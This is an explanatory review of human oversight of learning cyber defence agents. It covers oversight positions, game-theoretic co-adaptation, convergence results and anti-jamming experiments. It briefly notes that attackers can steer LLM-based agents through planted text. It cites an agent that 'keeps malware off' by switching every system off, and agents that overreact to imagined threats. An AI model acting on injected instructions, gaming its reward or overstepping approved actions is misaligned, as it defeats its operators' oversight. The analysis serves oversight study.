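# Human oversight of autonomous cyber defence agents when attackers and defenders both learn

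## Learning attackers, learning defenders and what human oversight means

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without a person ordering each one. It might isolate a machine, block a connection or rebuild a server from backup. One reason to use such agents is that human attention is scarce. Large organisations watch their networks from security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts from monitoring tools. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study that counted 4,484 alerts a day per team and found that overloaded analysts ignored 67 per cent of them. Attackers are also automating. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) begins with an attack in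 September 2025 that a language model ran with little human direction.

Automation is old in this field, and many centres run playbooks, which are fixed if-then scripts for routine events. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, distinguish agents from playbooks by their discretion. A playbook executes a response that somebody chose beforehand, while an agent selects among several permitted responses according to context. By that standard, few agents are in use. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, found none in operational use. Three years later, Yazdinejad and colleagues still describe fully independent agents as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

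Researchers call the attacking side the red agent and the defending side the blue agent. Either agent may learn. When each changes in response to the other, the process is called co-adaptation.

### One intrusion, from entry to restoration

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces a break-in through a test network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three staff workstations. The intruder takes over one of the public web servers through a known software flaw. From there, the intruder guesses a weak password on the time server, gains full control of it, finds stored credentials for the database and copies the records out.

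The blue agent sees much less of these events. Every five seconds it receives a few values for each machine, such as the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, and whether anyone has touched a decoy. The takeover of the web server adds one alert, which looks like the alerts from other malformed requests that morning. An administrator's routine health check produces a scan that the agent cannot tell from reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a session that overlaps with the intruder's. No value records whether an intruder controls a machine. The agent therefore has only partial observation, meaning that it must act on signals that fit more than one possible state of the network.

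At each poll the agent can isolate a machine, reboot it, turn up its logging, plant a decoy or do nothing. Isolating the public web server early would have stopped the attack but also disconnected everyone using the site. Waiting leaves the database open to attack. The right choice also depends on the opponent, since a decoy that holds a greedy intruder will scare off a cautious one.

Containment is only the first step of a response. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, describe recovery as six yes-or-no conditions: whether people or software have contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. In their example, ransomware has infected a server. The response disconnects the server and blocks traffic to the attacker's control machine, then searches the network for other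 machines contacting it. It then copies the full disk as evidence, wipes it, upgrades all servers to an operating system that still gets security patches, and restores from a trusted backup.

In the intrusion Du and Kiekintveld describe, evicting the attacker would also mean resetting the stolen credentials. Mohsin and colleagues list revoking access, blocking addresses and isolating machines among the actions that tools already automate. Some defensive actions are much easier to undo than others. A block can expire after an hour, but wiping a machine before copying the evidence destroys that evidence permanently.

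### The two kinds of learning agent

*COHORT* (2026) sorts defensive agents into four types: scripted agents, planners that reason over a model of the network, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents built on large language models. Most of the dispute about oversight concerns the last two types, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, which *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) defines as a function that maps situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. The agent picks an action, and a simulator works out the result and returns a reward. After many such steps, a second program adjusts the policy towards actions that scored well. Du and Kiekintveld's reward subtracts points when the intruder takes over a machine, gains rights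 or steals data, and also when the defence interrupts users. The agent receives only the total. A badly chosen reward leads to bad behaviour. CSET gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems and which succeeds by switching them all off.

A little notation helps later on. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the network at time $t$, $o_t$ what the agent observes and $a_t$ what it does. The policy turns the history of observations and actions into the next action. Gao and colleagues write the network's response as

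$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the attacker's methods. A defender trained against one $\theta$ has learned what its actions lead to when that attacker is present. If the attacker changes, $\theta$ changes, and the same action in the same state can have different results. Learning theorists call such an environment non-stationary.

Policies of this kind are also rigid because their neural networks usually have a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Adding a machine to the defended network or introducing a new defensive action therefore generally means retraining, as Oesch and colleagues explain. The policies also store what they have learned as numerical weights, which people find hard to interpret.

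Agents built on large language models start from general knowledge of security and work with text. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 14 billion parameters on 50,000 examples to read raw logs and estimate which of the six recovery conditions hold. The agent then proposes several actions, simulates the recovery after each, and carries out the most promising one. When the alerts differ from its predictions, it revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and plans again. In tests on logs of past incidents, it recovered up to 23 per cent faster than leading general-purpose models. These tests measure planning more than the ability to respond to an adapting attacker, because the attacker's moves in a log are already fixed.

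Language models can propose actions that look plausible but are wrong, and they can lose track of earlier findings in a long incident. Dotterrer and colleagues add that a language model processes instructions and data as a single stream, so an attacker can steer the agent by planting text in the material it reads. This weakness matters more than the others when an opponent is present. However, an agent built on a language model needs no hand-built simulator and can state its reasons in plain language, though these may not be its real reasons.

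### Three timescales of adaptation

Adaptation within a single engagement takes seconds or minutes and can change an agent's behaviour without altering its parameters. Gao and colleagues' agent revises its theory of the attack while its weights stay fixed. Du and Kiekintveld's agent infers from recent signals whether the intruder is the cautious or the greedy type and acts accordingly. Neither agent's software changes during the incident.

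Real learning during an engagement is possible in principle. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), a NATO research group's design, sets out three options for an agent aboard a military vehicle or aircraft. The agent could learn nothing during the mission and rely on databases loaded beforehand. It could learn only to report on enemy malware, with no effect on its own conduct. Or it could learn fully in real time, in which case, the group says, its databases, goals and policies all change as the environment does. Most people probably imagine this last option when they hear of a defender that learns at machine speed.

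Retraining is slower. Oesch and colleagues estimate that it takes thousands to millions of practice rounds, each starting from a known state. Nobody can reset a working network that often, so training normally happens in a simulator. Du and Kiekintveld instead train their agent in a realistic copy of a network, which takes three days. Larger systems can take far longer. CSET cites an agent for the video game DOTA 2 that trained for ten months, and warns that threats may change over such a period.

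*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) takes a defender trained against a fixed set of attacker actions and then gives the attacker new ones. Before the defender can adapt, somebody has to train an attacker to use the new actions well. Retraining this way therefore takes two rounds of learning, while a real attacker needs only one.

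The slowest changes come with new versions, when a developer swaps the underlying language model, redesigns the neural network or adds a capability. Results from the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) also applies this to AI systems that review other AI systems, arguing that the organisation should remeasure how far the two share blind spots after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning.

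Most published defenders stop learning once they have been trained. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, object that existing systems assume stationary network dynamics and that many agents train in static environments, which leaves them fitted to one network layout. Du and Kiekintveld state that their study does not cover attackers who retrain against the deployed defender or attacks on the defender's own learning. Their agent acts every five seconds, so three days of training hold at most about 52,000 decisions, which counts as unusually quick learning in a field where other methods need millions. "Machine speed" therefore describes how fast an agent acts, which is too fast for a person to approve each step, but need not describe how fast it learns.

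### What oversight consists of

Oversight is people's ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and redirect or stop it in time to affect the outcome. CSET interviewed 23 experts in government, industry, research and law, then listed six properties that a trustworthy system would need. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the intrusion above.

| Property | What CSET asks for | In the example |
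|---|---|---|
| Observability | Operators get enough data for an accurate, current picture | Staff can see which machines the agent has isolated |
| Directability | Operators can redirect or terminate the system | Staff can reconnect the web server or halt the agent |
| Auditability | The system logs decisions and their rationale for later review | Investigators can learn why the agent isolated that server |
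| Adaptability | The system copes with changes in the threat | The next intruder arrives by another route |
| Transferability | The system works in networks unlike its training environment | A ninth machine joins the network |
| Security | Nobody can leak, steal or compromise the agent | The intruder cannot copy the agent or tamper with it |

The list includes both adaptability and auditability, but CSET does not dwell on the tension between them. A defender that cannot change will fall behind, which is why adaptability is on the list. But the more an agent changes itself, the less last month's audit describes the agent running today. Auditability is also harder than keeping logs. A log can record that the agent isolated a server at 09:14 and which alerts preceded it, but the reason lies in weights that nobody can readily interpret.

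A human can direct an agent only while there is a working connection to it. Kott and colleagues require provisions for a human controller to observe, direct and modify their military agent, but they acknowledge that jamming or radio silence will often make this impossible.

Writers on human control usually distinguish three positions: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account of the first two, defining them by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can stop or alter it. Someone who must approve an action is in the loop, and someone who has thirty seconds to veto it is on the loop, even if their screens look similar. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and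 people hear about it afterwards, if at all.

Ghanem gives a cyber example of each. A person should approve the isolation of a production system if it can't be reversed automatically. The agent may block a suspicious source by itself if the block expires automatically and a supervisor can veto it. It may enrich and de-duplicate alerts unsupervised, because that work changes nothing on the network. Ghanem's criteria include how bad a mistake would be, whether it can be reversed, and whether a competent person has enough time to review the decision.

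The time criterion causes the most trouble. CSET notes that an agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, and Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity substation that a defence system may have to isolate within milliseconds. A veto gives people no control if they cannot use it in time. People are sometimes fast enough, however. CSET observes that large file transfers take time, that some attackers go slowly to avoid detection, and that defenders can sometimes slow the network or switch to manual operation while they catch up.

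Where people cannot keep pace, they can set limits beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe the same arrangement for power grids. Humans approve the architecture and the constraints, and the system chooses each response within them.

### What approval can guarantee

All of this depends heavily on the decision to approve an agent. What does that approval guarantee if the agent or its opponent changes afterwards?

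Suppose an organisation tests a blue agent for a month, is satisfied and connects it to the network. The test results show only how the agent's policy performed against the attackers in the test. If attackers then change, the same policy will meet situations that the testers never sampled, and the measured success rate may no longer apply. Limits on the agent's permissions still hold if something outside the agent enforces them. An agent without permission to wipe disks, for example, cannot wipe them whoever the opponent is. Permitted actions can still do harm, since isolating a healthy server at the wrong moment causes an outage. CSET expects that agents will sometimes overreact to imagined threats, and that a creative attacker may deceive them in ways that would not fool a human.

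If the agent changes, the organisation is running a policy that nobody approved. Ghanem proposes that people always make certain decisions, including whether to retrain or replace a model and whether to widen the set of actions it may take alone. This is partly because a defender that learns from attacks is learning from material that its opponent helped to choose.

This works when each change has a date, as with a retraining run or a new release. Full learning during a mission, the most ambitious of Kott and colleagues' options, has no such date. Adjustment within one incident doesn't have one either, and may be finished before a reviewer opens the log.

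Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as human involvement in a running system only if people can inspect how it behaves and revise the limits. They treat a choice that nobody can revisit as merely part of the design. The value of an approval therefore depends on how often reviewers return compared with how often the attacker or the defender changes. If both keep retraining and their strategies cycle instead of settling, there is no final version for reviewers to wait for.

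## Game theory of two learners facing each other

Since the 1950s, game theorists have asked whether two learners settle on stable strategies or keep changing them in response to each other, usually by studying contests far simpler than an intrusion. In one such contest, a sender transmits on one of two radio channels, A or B, in each time slot, and a jammer blocks one of them. The message gets through if they pick different channels.

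Suppose the sender uses A with probability $p$ and the jammer blocks A with probability $q$. The chance of success is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

If the sender and the jammer both choose evenly at random between A and B, half the messages get through, and neither side can change that alone. The formula gives 50 per cent when $q$ is one half, whatever $p$ is, and also when $p$ is one half, whatever $q$ is. If the jammer instead blocks A more often, with $q=0.6$, a sender that always uses B raises its success rate to 60 per cent. But if the jammer then always blocks B, the success rate falls to zero.

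Always using B is the sender's best response to $q=0.6$, meaning the policy that does best against that opponent. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, which here means $p=q=\tfrac12$. The sender's success rate at equilibrium, 50 per cent, is the value of the game, which is the highest rate the sender can guarantee and the lowest the jammer can force. A policy's exploitability is how far it falls short of the value against the opponent best suited to beat it. The sender's worst-case success rate is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so its exploitability is $|p-\tfrac12|$. This is zero when the sender mixes evenly and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the sender always uses B.

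### From one choice to a whole network

In an intrusion, each choice also changes the situation in which both sides make the next one. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the standard model. In the game theorist Raghavan's description, the players face one of several small games at each stage, and their choices determine both the payoff and the odds of which small game comes next. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, gives a modern definition. A two-player zero-sum stochastic game, or Markov game, consists of:

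- a set of states $s$, such as which machines the intruder controls and which the defender has isolated;
- a set of actions $a$ for the defender and another set of actions $b$ for the attacker;
- a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, the probability of each next state;
- a reward $r(s,a,b)$, which the defender gains and the attacker loses, with a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that makes later rewards count for less.

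The defender's policy $x$ and the attacker's policy $y$ give the probability of each action in each state. Starting from $s$, the defender can expect

$$V^{x,y}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k,b_k)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so that $V^{x,y^*}(s)\le V^{x^*,y^*}(s)\le V^{x^*,y}(s)$ for every state and every alternative policy. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria have the same value, $V^*(s)$. The exploitability of a defender policy $x$ is $V^*(s)-\min_y V^{x,y}(s)$. The duality gap is the sum of the defender's and attacker's exploitability, and it is zero only at equilibrium. Most of the results below measure this gap. The two-channel game is the special case with a single state.

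### Why guarantees for a single learner fail

In a stochastic game, an opponent who chooses $b$ takes the place of the attacker's methods $\theta$ in the earlier notation. If that opponent sticks to one policy $y$, the defender faces

$$P_y(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

which is an ordinary single-agent problem. Old experience stays valid and more of it gives better estimates, which is what the usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning rely on. When the attacker learns too, $y$ changes and the environment becomes non-stationary, so those proofs no longer apply. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made this objection early: the single-agent model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

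A long history can even make a learner slower to adapt. Suppose a sender has watched 1,000 slots with $q=0.6$, in which channel B was free about 600 times and A about 400 times. The jammer now switches to B permanently. A sender that always picks the channel with the better total record will fail on B for about another 200 slots before the totals are equal. After 10,000 slots of history, the same rule would lead to about 2,000 failures.

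In the single-agent theory, there is also an optimal policy that takes one definite action in each state. In the two-channel game, any such policy is as exploitable as possible. Littman's demonstration used a game whose optimal policy is probabilistic.

A better algorithm may not solve the defender's problem in the full game. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) cites earlier proofs that learning against an adversarial opponent in a Markov game faces barriers in both computation and the amount of data needed.

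### Averages that settle while play keeps moving

Learning theorists often aim for low regret, which is a weaker goal than finding the best policy. Regret is the average difference between what a player earned and what the best single fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does. In the two-channel game, at least one channel is free half the time or more, so a no-regret sender gets about 50 per cent of its transmissions through over a long run, even against a jammer that knows its algorithm.

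If both sides learn this way, their average policies approach equilibrium. Suppose each side's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ and the average success rate is $\bar u$. The sender's regret bound implies that no sender policy could have scored more than $\bar u+\varepsilon$ against the jammer's average policy, and the jammer's implies that no jamming policy could have held the sender's average policy below $\bar u-\varepsilon$. The duality gap of the two averages is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

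The policies in use at any moment are another matter. Write $u=p-\tfrac12$ and $v=q-\tfrac12$, and let each side shift its probability in whichever direction helps it, in proportion to how much it helps. The success formula then gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-2v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=2u.$$

Under these equations $u^2+v^2$ is constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium without getting closer. The sender drifts towards B, the jammer follows, the sender moves back towards A, and the jammer follows again. Over a full loop the sender's average is exactly one half, which is perfect play. But on a loop of radius 0.4, $p$ swings between 0.1 and 0.9, and at either extreme a jammer playing its best response could hold the sender's success rate to 10 per cent.

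Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that this happens far beyond two channels. Their result covers a large family of no-regret methods called "follow the regularized leader", which favour whatever has worked best so far but include a penalty for committing to it completely. When such learners meet in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium has both sides randomising over all their actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the two sides use different penalties. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

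That proof treats learning as continuous, but software learns in discrete steps. With a step of size $\eta$, each update in the two-channel game multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by $1+4\eta^2$, so the learners spiral away from equilibrium instead of circling it. At $\eta=0.05$, one loop takes about 63 rounds, and a pair that starts 0.1 from equilibrium takes about 320 rounds to reach the point where the sender uses only one channel.

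Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed that a standard method of this family, multiplicative weights, is also chaotic. They tracked the running payoff totals from which each player works out its policy. The volume of a small set of nearby starting totals grows exponentially, so two runs that begin almost identically soon differ. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to weather, where small errors in today's measurements ruin the forecast. For a supervisor, this means even an almost exact copy of a learning defender may be a poor guide to what the original will do later.

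### Fictitious play and double oracle

Fictitious play is older and simpler than these methods. In each round, each player looks at how often the opponent has used each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that in zero-sum games the frequencies converge to equilibrium. Unlike no-regret learning, it has no performance guarantee against an opponent who plays by some other rule, since anyone who knows the method can usually predict the next move from past play.

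Fictitious play can also converge extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a game of ten actions per side in which the gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed games with rate $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \geq 2$. The game for $k=4$ has 20 actions per side, and making the gap ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games were designed as worst cases, and ordinary games may converge much faster.

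Even the frequencies do not always converge to a single policy. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) adds an action for one side to a game equivalent to the two-channel one. In radio terms, the jammer gains an option that holds success to 25 per cent on either channel. Every $p$ from one quarter to three quarters is then equally good for the sender. Moon proves that in games like this, a player who starts without prior beliefs gets ever closer to the set of good policies but never settles on one of them. These results all concern frequencies over many rounds, whereas in any single round a fictitious player normally commits to one action, so in the two-channel game its current policy is always maximally exploitable.

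Double oracle keeps a list of policies for each side. It solves the small game that allows only the listed policies, then finds each side's best response to that solution from among all policies. Any response that does better than the current solution joins that side's list, and the procedure repeats. If the sender and jammer both start with only channel A, nothing gets through. The sender's best response is B, so B joins its list, and the sender now always succeeds. The jammer's best response is then also B. Once both channels are on both lists, the solution is for each side to use each channel half the time, and no other policy does better. In a finite zero-sum game, the procedure always stops eventually, and the mixture it stops at is an equilibrium of the full game. Before then, the mixture may be badly exploitable. Researchers who apply double oracle to network defence train each best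 response by reinforcement learning, so in practice stopping means only that training found no improvement.

### What an average hides from a reviewer

Suppose an organisation judges a learning defender by its average results over a month. On the loop of radius 0.4, the sender succeeds 50 per cent of the time on average and uses each channel half the time. These averages are accurate and look ideal, but the success rate swings between 34 and 66 per cent, and the sender never settles on an even split between channels. The version running when the reviewer signs off may be using one channel nine times in ten.

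Testers can do better by freezing the current version of the agent and training an attacker against it. This gives only a minimum for that version's exploitability, because a stronger attacker might exist. The result also goes out of date as the agent keeps learning. If the agent updates its policy every five seconds, which is how often Du and Kiekintveld's agent acts, a loop of 63 rounds takes just over five minutes.

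Deploying the average itself is difficult because, as *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out, it isn't clear how to average policies that neural networks represent. An organisation could instead keep every old version and draw one at random for each engagement, but it would then have to approve a great many versions. Double oracle is more convenient because its output is a list of policies with fixed probabilities. People can examine the list before deployment, and it stays the same until somebody trains a new one.

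Some learning rules do make the current policy converge, which theorists call last-iterate convergence. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) found that the speed depends on how quickly a learner discounts the past. One method that forgets quickly closes the gap to equilibrium at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. For a broad class of methods that forget slowly, they construct two-action games that keep the players far from equilibrium for arbitrarily long, even though the players' average policies converge. The sender with 10,000 slots of history had the same problem.

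Those results assume that each player learns what every action would have earned. A real defender usually sees only the result of the action it took, which is called bandit feedback. Fiegel and colleagues proved that when neither side sees the other's moves, the players' current policies can approach equilibrium no faster than $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for their average policies. As the sender nears an even mix, both of the jammer's options work about equally well, so the jammer learns almost nothing from its results. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes around 10,000 rounds for average policies and 100 million for current ones. At five seconds a round, that is 14 hours for average policies and nearly 16 years for current ones. The faster rate would return if the players could see each other's moves, which is another reason to invest in detecting what attackers do.

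Zhang's algorithm reaches the $T^{-1/4}$ rate in full Markov games, up to logarithmic factors, but only when both sides run it. Against any other opponent, its guarantee applies only if that opponent's policy stabilises, and an attacker has no reason to make that happen.

### The case for steady policies, and its price

A defender can avoid having to keep adapting to a learning attacker by holding to an equilibrium policy. The policy guarantees a minimum payoff against every opponent, so it needs no revision when attackers change, and an approval of it stays valid as long as the game stays the same. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, note that a sender at equilibrium is sure of at least the game's value, while any other policy might get less. I would still call such a defender only partly predictable, because supervisors know its probabilities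 but not its next action. They also need many logged decisions to tell correct randomising from a fault.

But equilibrium play misses opportunities. Against the jammer with $q=0.6$, it gets 50 per cent of transmissions through when 60 per cent was possible. In Zhang, Wu and Hu's simulations, a sender that learned faster than its jammer achieved 10 per cent more throughput than equilibrium play. Jia, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks*, likewise observe that stable solutions are usually not optimal.

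A defender can also take a middle course. At $p=0.4$ the sender gets 52 per cent through against that jammer and at least 40 per cent against any jammer. Compared with the 50 per cent that an even split guarantees, this gains two points but risks losing ten, which is a poor trade. Against a jammer that blocks A nine times in ten, the same shift gains eight points for the same risk. How much a defender gives up by playing safe therefore depends on how lopsided the real attackers are, and against crude, unchanging attacks it probably gives up a lot.

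Learning slowly is another compromise. Halving the step size in the two-channel game doubles the length of a loop, so reviewers have twice as long to examine it, but the sender also takes twice as long to leave a channel that the jammer has started to block.

### Where real networks depart from the theory

In the classical model, both players know the payoffs and the transition probabilities. Zhang's learners start without knowing either, but they see the exact state and receive a reward every round. A network defender instead sees ambiguous alerts and may learn of a theft only months later. Zhang's proof also requires that every state stay reachable from every other, whatever the two sides do. A network fails this condition if an intruder can copy its database, because nobody can return it to the state it was in before the copy.

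Not knowing the opponent's payoffs is a problem in itself. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), imagine two people matching pennies for snacks and drinks, where neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If one player predicts the other's next move and acts on the prediction, a competent opponent foresees this and changes the move. Foster and Young prove that in games like this, perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use, though their average behaviour may still look orderly to an outside observer.

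Real payoffs also vary with the time of day and the season. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez and Sim (2021) found that when payoffs vary periodically, even the learners' average strategies may fail to converge, although the equilibrium stays fixed.

The assumption that the two sides have strictly opposed interests may be the least realistic. A defender loses when it disconnects its own users, but a thief who wants the database gains nothing from that outage. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that when one side's loss is not the other's gain, the game has no common value and the short proof about averages no longer applies. In one-stage games, no-regret learning then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither side would have gained by committing to one fixed action throughout. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such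 a pattern can consist entirely of actions that are each worse than some alternative, whatever the opponent does.

The discouraging results hold more broadly. Cheung and Piliouras extend their proof of chaos to networks of many players and to some games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Radio jamming fits the theory better than most network defence, because a sender and a jammer want opposite things and quickly learn which of them succeeded.

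## Radio anti-jamming experiments with learning jammers

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of noise or false signals to disrupt someone else's radio link. It became an early test case for attackers and defenders that both learn because the problem is small. A sender typically has about ten channels, may pick a new one every hundredth of a second, and finds out almost at once whether the message arrived. Success is also easy to measure, as the share of transmissions that get through.

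Older defences against jamming did not use learning. According to Jia and colleagues, radios first hopped between channels in a preset sequence, then adjusted their settings as interference changed. The newest systems learn how the jammer behaves and choose channels on their own.

### Fixed, reactive and learning jammers

The simplest jammers transmit without regard to what the sender does. They transmit constantly, pick channels at random, or sweep through the channels in order. Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021) call these jammers elementary in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*. A reactive jammer listens first and transmits where it detects a signal. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2017) rate it the most harmful of the types they model in *Two-dimensional Anti-jamming Mobile Communication Based on Reinforcement Learning*.

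A jammer can react without learning. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulate a jammer that becomes less sensitive after jamming a slot, to save energy, and more sensitive after staying silent for one. Its actions depend on the sender, but its rule, unlike a learning jammer's, never changes, so the sender still faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

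A jammer that follows a fixed rule is easy to exploit. In simulations by Pourranjbar and colleagues, the jammer always attacks the strongest signal, so the sender uses some of its power on a decoy channel and communicates on the others. With one user and three channels, the receiver still gets more than half the signal power it would get without a jammer.

The terms used in published papers can obscure whether a jammer learns or only reacts. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a method for predicting a jammer's next move from the last few rounds. The method assumes that the jammer follows a fixed decision rule, so "opponent-aware" in the title does not mean that the opponent learns.

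### Leader-follower and Markov models

Researchers use two main models of the contest. In a Stackelberg game, one side leads by committing to a strategy and the other follows by responding to it. If the jammer leads with strategy $y$, the sender picks its best response $x^*(y)$, and the jammer chooses $y$ knowing that this will happen:

$$\max_y U_J\big(y,x^*(y)\big),\qquad x^*(y)=\arg\max_x U_S(y,x),$$

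where $U_J$ and $U_S$ are the payoffs of the jammer and the sender. Jia and colleagues describe a version with one jammer leading and several users following. The users also compete with each other for channels.

In the two-channel game, moving first is no disadvantage if the leader reveals only its probability of choosing each channel, since half the messages still get through. But a follower that can see which channel the leader actually chose before making its own choice always wins, so fast reactive jammers are dangerous even if they don't learn.

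Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study uses the other model, the Markov game, in which both sides choose at the same moment. The state is a picture of the recent radio spectrum. The sender chooses one of ten channels, and the jammer chooses three neighbouring ones. The sender's reward is the worst signal quality during the hop, and the jammer earns a reward when a transmission fails.

However, the sender can't observe the jammer's choices directly, so Zhang and colleagues treat the jammer as part of the environment when they train the sender. Jia and colleagues note that engineers often do this because accurate information about a jammer is hard to get. The resulting algorithm does not have the guarantees of equilibrium play, and it depends on learning quickly enough to keep up with the jammer.

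### How deep Q-learning picks a channel

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate $Q(S,a)$, the total future reward the sender can expect from using channel $a$ when the recent spectrum looks like $S$. An early version, *Anti-jamming Communications Using Spectrum Waterfall* (2017), fed the raw spectrum into the network, much as other researchers had trained agents on raw video. Zhang and colleagues use a grid of 200 frequency bands by 200 milliseconds. The network turns this grid into ten numbers, one per channel, and a standard agent uses the channel with the highest number.

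After each hop the sender knows the reward $r$ and the new spectrum picture $S'$. Training adjusts the network's weights $w$ to shrink the squared error

$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(S',a';w^-)-Q(S,a;w)\Big)^2,$$

where $w^-$ is an older copy of the weights that keeps the target steady. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1. If a hop earns 5 and the best estimate for the next hop is 4, the target is 5.4. The agent therefore hardly looks beyond the next hop. It also forgets quickly, because it trains only on its latest 1,000 hops, which is ten seconds of experience.

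They add a second output that predicts each channel's power during the next hop. The sender then favours channels with a high estimated reward and little predicted power. Under bandit feedback, the sender learns the reward for only the channel it used. The receiver measures power on all ten channels, so each hop supplies ten corrections for the prediction, which partly makes up for that limit.

Most agents of this kind must also explore, meaning that they sometimes pick a channel at random to find out whether conditions have changed.

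### When both sides keep learning

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a contest between a sender and a jammer that both retrained during the test. Two of the 16 channels were good at any time, and the good pair shifted in a regular pattern that the sender had to learn. After 500,000 time slots of training, the sender found a good channel about 95 per cent of the time, or a little over 85 per cent if it picked at random in one slot out of ten.

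The jammer then began alternating between listening, retraining and jamming, and the exploring sender's accuracy fell to 14 per cent on average. A sender choosing at random would find a good channel 12.5 per cent of the time, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of learning. The sender kept learning throughout, but its accuracy recovered only occasionally and briefly.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues tried three defences against the same jammer. One sometimes picks less favoured channels at random, adjusting how often it does so according to recent accuracy. It raised accuracy to 39 per cent assuming the sender can tell whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good, and to about 30 per cent without that assumption. A second defence, which raised accuracy to about 52 per cent, trains two policies that move between channels in very different ways and switches between them when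 accuracy falls too low.

In the best defence, which scored about 90 per cent, the sender trains its own imitation of the jammer. When the imitation predicts an attack on the sender's preferred channel, the sender usually picks another at random. The imitation chose the same channel as the real jammer 82 per cent of the time, and changing its network size or reward made little difference. But this defence assumes that the attacker is a deep reinforcement learning agent of the same general kind, and the defence that assumed least about the attacker performed worst.

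In *Know Thy Enemy* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues take opponent modelling further. They infer the jammer's current strategy by imitation and look for the best response to it, whereas earlier work aimed for the equilibrium of the jamming game. The best response should beat equilibrium play for as long as the inference is right. Zhang and colleagues object that this method requires the sender to know which actions the jammer can take, and even which one it took at each step.

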